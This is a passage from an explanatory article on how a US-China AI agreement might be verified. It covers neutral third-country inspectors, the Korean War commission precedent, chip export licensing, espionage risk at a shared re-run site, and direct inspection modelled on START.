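The comparison with nuclear warheads fails because AI models can be copied. A country that destroys a warhead has one fewer, but a developer that deletes a model may have another copy. This is one reason to check chips instead, since they can be counted and sealed. But chips, unlike warheads, are in constant lawful use. Verification would also require an AI company to let foreigners near its newest methods, which are most valuable while they are new, whereas a warhead's design belongs to a government and may be decades old.

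The exercises also did not test the political question, because Britain and Norway are NATO allies and each had good reason to want the other to succeed.

### Who would count as neutral

Astralis gives ten examples of middle powers: Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Five of them are in NATO. In November, Britain, Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined the United States in a declaration on securing AI supply chains. Only Switzerland is neither in NATO nor part of the declaration. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

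Countries outside those ten could also serve as verifiers. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the same declaration but also belong to the BRICS group with China. A country that could lose something by damaging its relations with either side may be more acceptable than one with no ties to either.

The two powers could also each choose inspectors they trust. They tried this after the Korean War, when a commission of four "neutral" nations was to check that neither side brought in extra weapons. The American-led command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Korean side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Although each side trusted the members it had nominated, neither trusted the commission as a whole. Each side accused the other of cheating or obstruction, and in 1956 the American-led command made the inspection teams leave the South.

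Equipment may be a bigger problem than alliances. In November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. Singapore's government would apparently need Washington's permission to equip a shared site for re-running jobs. An American cloud company could equip one more easily, but China would have little reason to trust the result.

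American law can require an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores abroad, so a neutral inspectorate would need to keep its files on its own servers. It could afford servers for notes and camera footage, but for a site that re-runs frontier training jobs, it would have to buy large numbers of chips from one or both parties to the agreement.

Such a site would be one of the world's most attractive espionage targets, because it would handle both countries' secrets. Belfield cites RAND, an American research organisation, which grades AI security from one to five. In 2024 no AI company reached level three, which protects against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, let alone the higher levels needed against capable states. A small country would need better security than the richest AI companies had then. Its own engineers might also be tempted to steal secrets, since anyone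 who learned how a leading laboratory trains its models could use the knowledge at home.

### If the two powers prefer to do it themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly left neutral countries out of their nuclear treaties. Under the START treaty, which Scher and Thiergart cite as a precedent for monitored gates, each side could station inspectors outside some of the other's missile plants. Direct inspection appeals to governments because they believe their own experts more readily than a foreigner's report.

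An inspector from a rival country also collects intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who value AI safety talks partly for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington would lose much of that information if a Swiss inspector went instead and reported only whether China was complying. Beijing might prefer a Swiss inspector for the same reason.

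Neither China nor the United States is close to admitting foreign inspectors. China's rules let its own regulators examine training data and algorithms, but give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory during development, according to an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A foreign inspector would be asking for more access than independent Chinese evaluators have. American companies have begun to let evaluators in, but the June 2026 order barred foreigners from two models even within the United States, and Trump has said he doesn't want to share American advances with China.

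If frontier countries ever agree on limits, the most likely arrangement is probably a mixture of direct inspection and hosting by a third country. Each side could send its own people to count the other's chips, because counting reveals little about how a model works. A rival's inspectors could learn the most from re-running jobs, so a third country might host that work and control access to the building while engineers from both powers watched each other. The third country would have a smaller role than the independent referee some advocates have in mind, but it would still be hard to replace.

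Non-frontier countries can work on verification equipment before there is a treaty. The Oxford report argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky to join. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong from Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to develop tests whose results outsiders can confirm without seeing a model's weights or data. The scientists could borrow the Norwegian method by putting a worthless model on a pod of 128 ordinary chips, having one team hide a forbidden training run, and seeing whether a second team can find it without learning anything else.
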